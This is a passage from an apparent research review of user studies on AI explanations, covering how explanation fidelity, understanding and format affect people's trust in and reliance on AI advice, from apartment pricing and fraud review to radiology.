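Another possible cause is that people learned to value apartments as the model did. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had used the clear two-feature model began to make first guesses closer to its predictions, before they had seen those predictions. Learning the model's approach helps when the model is right, but someone who values bathrooms as it does may be less likely to notice when its prediction is absurd.

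The simulation question could have affected decisions. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price with their guess about the model's prediction still on the screen, and a high guess could have raised their estimate. This can't fully explain the disadvantage of clear models, which also appeared in the fourth experiment, where there was no simulation question. But in other evaluations too, a simulation task just before a decision may influence that decision.

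Self-reports didn't predict decisions any better than the simpler tasks did. In the first experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the predictions of the clear two-feature model than in those of the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

### A questionnaire that was related to performance

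Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a positive link between self-reports and performance. They asked 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions that needed common sense, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. Participants saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds, all written by the researchers.

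Afterwards, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about the explanations, with statements like "I understood the agent's reasoning". Scores correlated at 0.56 with trust, measured by a separate questionnaire, and at 0.15 with the number of correct answers. Trust and the number of correct answers also correlated at about 0.15.

Given these figures, if we picked two participants at random, the one who rated the explanations higher would also report more trust about 70% of the time, but would have more correct answers only about 55% of the time. Chance alone would give 50% in both cases.

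Even the small link with performance may not mean that understandable explanations improved anyone's answers. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, so people who knew they were doing well may have rated the explanations more generously. People who gave higher ratings also didn't accept more of the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so they may just have been better at the questions. Some people give high ratings on any questionnaire, which could partly explain the link with trust.

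The results look different when we compare kinds of explanation rather than people. On the questionnaire, which is scored from 30 to 210, counterfactuals averaged 177 and a table of probabilities averaged 145, a significant difference. But no kind of explanation led to significantly more trust, more correct answers or more acceptance of advice than any other. Across the eight groups, average questionnaire and trust scores had a correlation of about 0.55, but with only eight averages it would need to exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant. Each group had about 36 people, so the study could easily have missed modest differences in performance.

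Silva and colleagues' questionnaire therefore gives some information about which users feel comfortable with a system, and a little about which users do well. The study doesn't show that the questionnaire can identify explanations that improve decisions.

### Perceived and actual understanding

Baer and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of their own understanding predict their results on a test of understanding. In their study, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. A heatmap showed which part of each chart the AI had used. The heatmap was fully correct for one group, while for the other three groups 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. After 20 practice charts with feedback, people predicted the AI's answers for 20 more and then rated the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI.

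When the heatmaps were fully correct, people's ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is partly because people in the 55% group seem to have differed little in how much they understood. If they had all been guessing, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. This can't explain the result in the 85% group, where the standard deviation was 18 points. Some people in that group clearly understood more than others, but most of the ratings didn't reflect the difference. With about 50 people per group, though, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly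 ±0.3.

Two tests of actual understanding can also give different results. Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern the AI used, which was a local peak or dip. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who described it correctly had also predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. But 11 of the 23 people who predicted that well gave a wrong description or none. Some may have understood the pattern but been unable to describe it, while others may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the pattern.

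Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, measured both kinds of understanding for a system that recommends a restaurant to a group of friends. Each of 271 participants saw recommendations based on one of three rules: choose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating is highest, or the one with the most ratings above three. They got a written explanation, a written explanation with a chart, or no explanation.

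Participants answered 72% of the test questions correctly and rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7. The explanations had no significant effect on either measure. The choice of rule affected both, but not in quite the same way:

- People did significantly better on the test with the lowest-rating rule than with the rule that counts ratings above three.
- People felt that they understood the total-rating rule significantly better than the rule that counts ratings above three.

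Both measures therefore suggest avoiding the same rule, but no rule is clearly best on both. The paper doesn't report whether people who felt they understood more also scored higher.

Participants rated their understanding lower after the test than before it, perhaps because the questions exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Among people with written explanations, 91% of answers were correct when they had to say whether a recommendation was a mistake, 81% when they had to predict the recommendation, and only 54% on "what if" questions, where they had to choose a change that would alter it. Spotting mistakes was easier partly because there were only two possible answers, but a single simulation score would still have hidden how much trouble people had with the "what if" questions.

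Perceived and actual understanding agreed much better in an experiment reported in *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026). Munduku gave 122 people recommendations for films, concerts and other activities, each with the same six explanatory sentences in a different order. Some orders began with the kinds of information, such as price or travel, that the person had emphasised in earlier written answers.

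| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers about the explanation | Agreed that they understood it | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answers | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| The person's own answers, arranged by a language model | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| Another person's answers | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Everyone else's answers combined | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

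The two measures of understanding ranked the orders almost identically. A likely reason is that the questions were about the text. Readers can often tell whether they have followed six sentences, but they find it harder to tell whether they have correctly worked out a model they can't see. The test also partly measured memory, because people could no longer see the explanation when they answered.

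Better understanding had no detectable effect on whether people would accept the recommendation to go to a concert. It may still have improved their decisions, since there is no right answer about whether to go, and a person who understands the price and the journey may have good reason to stay at home.

Waterschoot and Tintarev cite a broader survey of research on explanations by Yao Rong and colleagues, which similarly found that explanations increased perceived understanding but had mixed effects on actual understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites the same survey as finding inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

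### When a simpler measure can stand in for decisions

Simulation tasks are clearly useful when people need to know what a model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom apartment by checking the model's formula to see how much it added for each bathroom. The same understanding would help an auditor find a model's faults, even though it didn't protect people estimating prices from them.

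Baer and colleagues defend simulation as a minimum requirement for decision support. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a controlled test, it is unlikely to help them make decisions. The apartment experiments partly support this. The clear eight-feature model was the hardest to simulate, and people who used it also made the least accurate price estimates for ordinary apartments. Simulation results would have been a correct reason to avoid it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared in each of the first two experiments.

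People can benefit from a model without being good at simulating it. People who used the black-box models were worse at predicting the model's output than people who used the clear two-feature version, but their price estimates were about as good, and much better than those of people who had no model. Good simulation results therefore aren't enough to expect better decisions, though poor ones are still a reason to look for confusion or overload.

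A simplified decision task is probably a better substitute. It can use volunteers and invented cases, as long as people see the AI's advice and are free to ignore the explanation. Its steps should also match the intended use. If nurses will see a triage model's ranking straight away, a test that makes them choose first may make them more attentive than they would be on the ward. Asking them to think aloud could have the same effect.

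The test also needs enough bad advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, only six of the 24 recommendations were wrong, so overall accuracy hid the most important difference. Evaluators can include more errors, report results for good and bad advice separately, and weight them by how often the real AI is wrong. They should keep errors infrequent enough that participants still have some trust in the AI, because otherwise the results won't apply to the real system.

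Trust and preference ratings are better for predicting whether people will want to use a system than how well they will use it. Even for the first purpose, the ratings should come from people who have used the explanations to make decisions, because people who had only predicted the AI's output preferred the opposite design. Higher trust alone isn't an improvement, since misleading explanations can also raise it.

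Ratings of understanding seem most informative when the explanation is accurate and people have had a chance to test what they know. A lower rating can also be a sign of progress. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people were less satisfied with the detail of feature scores when they had only a notice explaining what the scores covered than when they also had a chatbot offering further information. The notice may have made them more aware of what was missing. An evaluator who looked only at satisfaction might remove the notice, leaving users happier but more likely to apply the explanation where it doesn't hold.

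## Experiments on explanation quality, trust and reliance

People ought to trust a system more when it works well, and good explanations are supposed to help them judge whether it does. Researchers have tested this by changing the quality of the explanation, the model or both, and measuring trust. Fewer experiments also measured whether people followed the right advice.

### Fidelity and model accuracy

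In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to mark 15 tweets as offensive or not. Participants then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's answer to each. One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, 3%.

Some participants saw only the classifier's answer. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those that had most influenced the classifier or four chosen at random. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. With the influential words, the classifiers gave the same answer as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random words.

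The table shows average trust on a questionnaire. The study had 286 valid participants, or about 32 for each combination.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of the highlights did. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where random highlights lowered trust. Faithful highlights never raised trust above the level people reported without highlights.

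Participants could notice a bad classifier because they could judge the tweets for themselves, but people often can't judge an AI's advice for themselves. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an adviser only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

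Participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' study didn't behave as their trust ratings would suggest. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% accurate classifier, people did this at 36% of opportunities when they saw faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none, although the group without highlights reported the most trust. The words that drive an accurate classifier are often the rude ones, and highlighting them might make even a wrong answer look justified. But this classifier was wrong so rarely that each person had only about one chance to be misled, which means the 36% represents around 11 people and the 6% around two.

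Random highlights also look like nonsense, so the drop in trust may have come from their appearance rather than their low fidelity. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need explanations that look sensible but misrepresent the model.

### High fidelity and undeserved trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, created explanations like this for a model that advises judges on bail. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider past jail terms and past failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the other two facts, and was about 83% accurate.

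Of these students, 41 saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers measured fidelity as how often an explanation's rules gave the same answer as the model.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
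| Explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading explanation raised trust almost tenfold. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also mostly focused on whether race and gender appeared.

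A misleading explanation can have high fidelity because inputs are often correlated. Suppose a model decides bail by race, and one neighbourhood in the data contains everyone of one race and nobody else. A rule based on the neighbourhood would match all the model's decisions without mentioning race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity by this measure can hide an input that users would object to.

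A masking test would be more likely to expose the problem. Hiding a defendant's past jail terms from the bail model would not change its answers, because it never used them. Evaluators who report high fidelity therefore need to state whether they tested only the explanation's answers or also the inputs it names.

Letting users ask questions may offer some protection. In a follow-up, six other students could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one would have deployed it.

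### Explanations without content

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that almost any coherent explanation will satisfy users more than none, so outperforming a group that gets no explanation proves little. They tested this by having online workers practise on up to ten chess puzzles, with a program recommending a move whenever the workers made a mistake. The workers then tried up to five puzzles without help.

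One group got only the recommended moves. Another also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

On the final puzzles, average scores were 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. The scoring rewards speed and few moves, so a two-move solution would earn 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48. Scores were significantly higher after useful explanations than after empty ones, but not significantly higher than after none. The groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of how well the program explained itself, so a developer who relied on the survey would have missed the benefit of the useful explanations.

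The results don't support the broader claim, because empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied than no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people per group, the survey could also have missed differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. But according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), several other experiments showed that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust in an AI's recommendations.

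People may notice a bad explanation only when they can compare it with a better one. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) showed 99 people headlines suggested by language models. The researchers had told the models to give false reasons for some of the headlines. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust didn't differ significantly. When they ranked the responses side by side, they trusted the ones with false reasons less than the ones with ordinary reasons. Most users see only one explanation at a time, so they wouldn't be able to make this comparison.

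An explanation's content helps when people need it for the task. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. Explanations of which settings to change made people more successful and more confident, whether the explanations were charts, rules or text. These explanations contained information that the recommendation alone lacked, and people could see the result after each attempt.

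### Perceived understanding and perceived trust

If explanations increase trust by helping people understand a system, researchers might expect the extra trust to be well founded. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, examined this link between understanding and trust with 128 people and seven visual explanations of AI predictions, such as a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw every explanation with and without an accompanying text by a language model. Each time, they rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding the model that made the prediction and one about trusting the prediction.

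The text raised both ratings. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

- The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points.
- Each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 more points of trust.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points, out of a total increase in trust of 0.255.

Perceived understanding therefore accounted statistically for about 94% of the increase in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis can't prove a causal mechanism. They controlled whether people saw the text, not how much people felt they understood.

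Other causes could produce the same pattern. Suppose that fluent writing impresses 40% of participants, who rate both their trust and their understanding one point higher, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. Both averages rise by 0.4 points, and each person's change in trust equals their change in perceived understanding. The analysis would attribute the whole increase in trust to perceived understanding, even though the writing style caused both increases. Trusting a system more could also make people feel that they understand it better.

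The text also gave people direct reasons for trust. Truss and colleagues had asked the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and the circuit-board text included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could reassure people without helping them understand the model any better. An earlier round with 63 people and a different language model gave similar results, so a fluke is less likely, but the same doubts about the cause remain.

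Even a proven causal link wouldn't show that the trust was appropriate, because participants made no decisions with the AI and the study didn't compare trust in correct and incorrect predictions. Truss and colleagues say the text may have created an "illusion" of understanding. Baer and colleagues found something similar among people who had seen inaccurate heatmaps. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend also testing comprehension, error detection and reliance.

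### Equal trust with good or bad reliance

Unlike a trust score, the two measures from the earlier triage example show which recommendations people follow. *Explain To Decide* (2023) calls them relative AI reliance, the share of correctable mistakes that a person corrects, and relative self-reliance, the share of misleading advice that the person resists.

In that example, a nurse alone gets 70 of 100 decisions right. Only the AI is right in 20 cases, and only the nurse in 10. Suppose two nurses with these same results give the AI the same trust rating, and each changes 15 answers to match the AI's.

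| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Switches when only the AI is right (20 cases) | 15 | 5 |
| Switches when only the nurse is right (10 cases) | 0 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 0% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 85 | 65 |

Nurse A makes 15 more correct decisions with the AI than alone, while nurse B makes five fewer. Neither average trust nor the total number of switches shows this difference. The switch fraction, a measure in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), would also be the same for both nurses. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

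People can also trust one system more than another on average but be influenced equally by both. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Across all participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), those who reported more trust in a fact-checking AI agreed with it more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But the correlation was negative within each of the study's three groups, two that saw explanations and one that didn't. Both results can hold only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and average agreement.

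Many experiments report only total reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), for example, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly increased how often people relied on the AI, but single-value counterfactuals did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the cases. An increase in total reliance could come from behaviour like nurse A's or nurse B's.

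An explanation can also improve one of the two percentages and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature scores alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Whether such a change improves decisions overall depends on how often only the AI is right and how often only the person is. If an explanation raises relative AI reliance by 10 percentage points and lowers relative self-reliance by 10, the nurse above gains two correct decisions and loses one. If the AI got worse, so that only the nurse was right in 20 cases and only the AI in 10, the same explanation would lead to one fewer correct decision overall.

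### Following the AI whether or not it is right

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations helping. In those experiments, the AI was more accurate alone than when a person made the decision with its help. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The same is true of Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, where people with explanations were right 74% of the time and the AI 75%. People in these experiments could have improved their results by copying the AI's answers without judging its advice.

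Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw highlighted phrases or written arguments. Each condition had around 100 people.

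On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right on 84% of reviews, a one-point gain when it was right is enough to cancel a five-point loss when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

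Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did five points better with explanations of its answer than with its confidence alone. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less.

More people found explanations useful when a human expert wrote them than when the AI did, but the accuracy of people's decisions didn't differ significantly for either kind of review. For beer reviews, 53% found the expert's explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%.

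More recent results also suggest that explanations do more to persuade people than to help them judge advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct from incorrect advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people new to AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when switching would correct a mistake and 73.3% of the time when it would create one. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were better at telling the two situations apart.

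### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation might be less one-sided if it also gave reasons to doubt the AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates. Participants judged a language model's answers to eight hard science and maths problems, half of which the model got wrong. They had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The table shows how often they accepted the model's answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's results.

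| What participants saw besides the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's written reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

Only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject clearly more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only explanation that helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because people who read the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements overall. Each group also had only 25 people, so even the gap between 54% and 60% could be due to chance.

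Doubting an AI's answer improves accuracy only if the person can then find a better one. Bansal and colleagues had the AI argue for two answers when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

### Which component scores affect trust and reliance

These experiments tested fidelity against trust and behaviour together, but did not do this for any other automatic score, such as stability or localisation.

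| Component or score | Effect on trust or ratings | Effect on appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, with faithful or random highlights | Higher trust for one classifier out of three | No clear improvement |
| Acceptable inputs in the explanation | Much higher trust, even in a biased model | Not measured |
| Useful rather than empty content | No significant effect on satisfaction | Not measured, though people later solved puzzles better |
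| Perceived understanding | Rises with trust, but the cause is unclear | Not measured |
| Expert rather than automatic explanations | More people found them useful | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Arguments for and against | Not compared here | Promising, but the study was small |

The best evidence that explanations can improve reliance comes from a study of how easy they are to use. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) compared highlights with written explanations, which took more work to follow. People accepted wrong advice less often with highlights, on both medium and hard tasks. This fits the idea that people check an AI's advice when checking takes little effort. An evaluator could measure that effort by giving people a mixture of right and wrong advice and timing how long they take to find the errors with each explanation.

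## Studies with practitioners and pooled results

Professionals may be better than volunteers at checking an AI's advice because they know the work, but they may also have less time to read an explanation and less need for one. Few experiments have included them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI involved a user study, and about 5% tested a real task with the people who normally do it.

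### Two studies of payment fraud

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online shop. The shop uses an AI model to score each payment's risk. It automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts mostly see the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

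The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the details of each purchase. They then reviewed 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that affected the score most, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

With only the details, the analysts made 62% of decisions correctly. Adding the score reduced this to 51%, about chance level, and adding explanations raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%. Explanations therefore seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. Even for SHAP, which had the largest gain, the margin of error is about as big as the gain.

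Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and explanation methods, but changed the design to match the analysts' real work (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022).

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or refer to a senior analyst |
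| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Controls | Details only; details and score | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |

This time the explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions compared with the score alone, and two of the three methods made the analysts significantly slower. The table below compares the two sets of results. Its second column shows the first study's accuracy recalculated for a fraud rate of 15%, assuming analysts would catch the same share of fraud and approve the same share of legitimate payments as before.

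| What analysts saw | First study, accuracy | First study, recalculated | Second study, accuracy | Second study, revenue lost | Second study, seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
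| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Changing only the fraud rate alters the first study's ranking. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud approve most payments, which lowers their accuracy when half of the payments are fraudulent. At the real rate, all three explanation methods would have beaten the payment details alone.

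The recalculated figures are also within three points of the second study's in every condition except the one where analysts saw only the details and the score. In that condition, they did ten points worse in the first study than in the second. The apparent benefit of explanations in the first study therefore came largely from comparing decisions made with them to one unusually bad set of 200 decisions. Chance could have caused that result, or the analysts may not yet have known how to use the score in an experiment like this.

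Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any condition in either study. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated what each mistake costs the shop:

- Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, counting fees, penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract.
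- Rejecting an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value. The shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing later purchases worth three times as much, and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.

Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, and rejecting a legitimate one costs $80. An analyst who can't refer the payment to anyone should reject it if the chance of fraud is above about 21%. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than was lost in any condition of the experiment. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also the largest loss of revenue, although the differences in revenue weren't significant.

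Both studies compared explanations with the score alone, which is the right baseline for measuring what an explanation adds. The second study also included two kinds of fake explanation as controls, to test whether an explanation's content matters. One showed features chosen at random, and the other showed useless features such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts lost about as much revenue with these as with the real explanations. Neither team reported a fidelity score, but random features presumably have very little fidelity, so this comparison is the closest either study comes to testing whether fidelity matters to practitioners. The order of the conditions weakens this test, because the analysts saw the fake explanations last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then.

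The second study had larger samples, but with 500 payments per condition and a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, half as many as each explanation method had in the first study. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. This drop of about ten points is well within the margin of error of about 16 points, so the explanations could have made fraud detection noticeably worse, or slightly better, without the study detecting it. For overall accuracy, the margin is about five points. The study is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one.

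The score saved analysts an average of 28 seconds per payment. This average includes a ten-minute penalty for each referral to a senior analyst. Referrals fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Analysts took 6 to 16 seconds longer per payment when they saw explanations as well as the score. The slowdown remained for SHAP and TreeInterpreter after the researchers used regression to adjust for differences between the three analysts.

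The explanations would have looked much better if judged only by the analysts' ratings. The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and between 27% and 36% with real explanations, but they didn't refer fewer payments. They also rated the available information much lower when the explanations were fake. The ratings could therefore separate sensible explanations from nonsense, but higher ratings didn't come with better decisions. The ratings were also inconsistent between studies. Analysts liked LIME least in the first study but were most confident with it in the second, although the questions were different.

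Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. The first study's result was also less positive than they suggest. Their paper and its later conference version, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), both call the gain in accuracy statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

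In interviews afterwards, the three analysts said they used the explanations in different ways. One stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and another carefully double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and information about how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments.

### Matching papers to reviewers

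Some of the same researchers then worked on academic peer review, in which an editor chooses suitable reviewers for a paper from a model's list. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) began with a proxy task for 271 crowd workers. Each worker read a short summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it described. They also saw a model's score for how similar each article was to the summary.

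Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, with three articles on the same subject that differed only in small details. On these, the article with the highest score was correct a third of the time, no better than guessing.

| What workers saw besides the scores | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Highlighted summary sentences | 36.7% |
| Highlights of passages that match the summary | 58.6% |

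SHAP highlights made people significantly worse at choosing the right article. They mark the words that affected the model's similarity score, and on hard questions that score contained no useful information about which article was right. In one example, about a volcano in Chile, only the correct article mentioned rising rivers, and SHAP didn't clearly highlight that detail. The best highlights came from a method that found the sentences in each article closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary, without explaining the model. Workers who used it were also about nine seconds faster on hard questions than workers with no highlights.

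Most workers in every group called their highlights helpful, including those whom the highlights had made less accurate.

Kim and colleagues had chosen SHAP from three feature-score methods by comparing how far each method's scores differed from random ones. SHAP passed this component check but still harmed decisions. They didn't test the two rejected methods on people, so SHAP may have been the best of three unhelpful methods.

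It isn't known whether these results carry over to peer review. In a blog post about the fraud and peer-review projects, Chen and Talwalkar wrote that they planned to test the matching highlights in more realistic settings, but no such test seems to have appeared. Results could well differ in peer review. Each summary in the proxy task had exactly one correct article, because the researchers had added a detail that only that article contained, whereas a submitted paper may have several suitable reviewers, some of whom the editor may already know. Reviewers' publications are also much longer than a news article, so highlights that fit on one screen in the experiment might become unmanageable.

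Chen and Talwalkar also report that simulated users gave results consistent with the negative findings on fraud.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations clearly improved task performance in two preregistered experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 Siemens factory workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw an AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the regions that influenced the score.

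| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Accurate advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of faulty and normal images that people identified correctly. It gives both groups equal weight even though only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion.

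The factory workers accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice, without taking longer. The radiologists accepted more advice but overruled fewer of the AI's errors, though the difference in overruled errors may be due to chance. They did not find more lesions with heatmaps, and all of their improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Both experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to the AI's errors. The AI's published results imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Hundreds of decisions about five images can show how people reacted to those images, but other errors might have been much harder or easier to spot.

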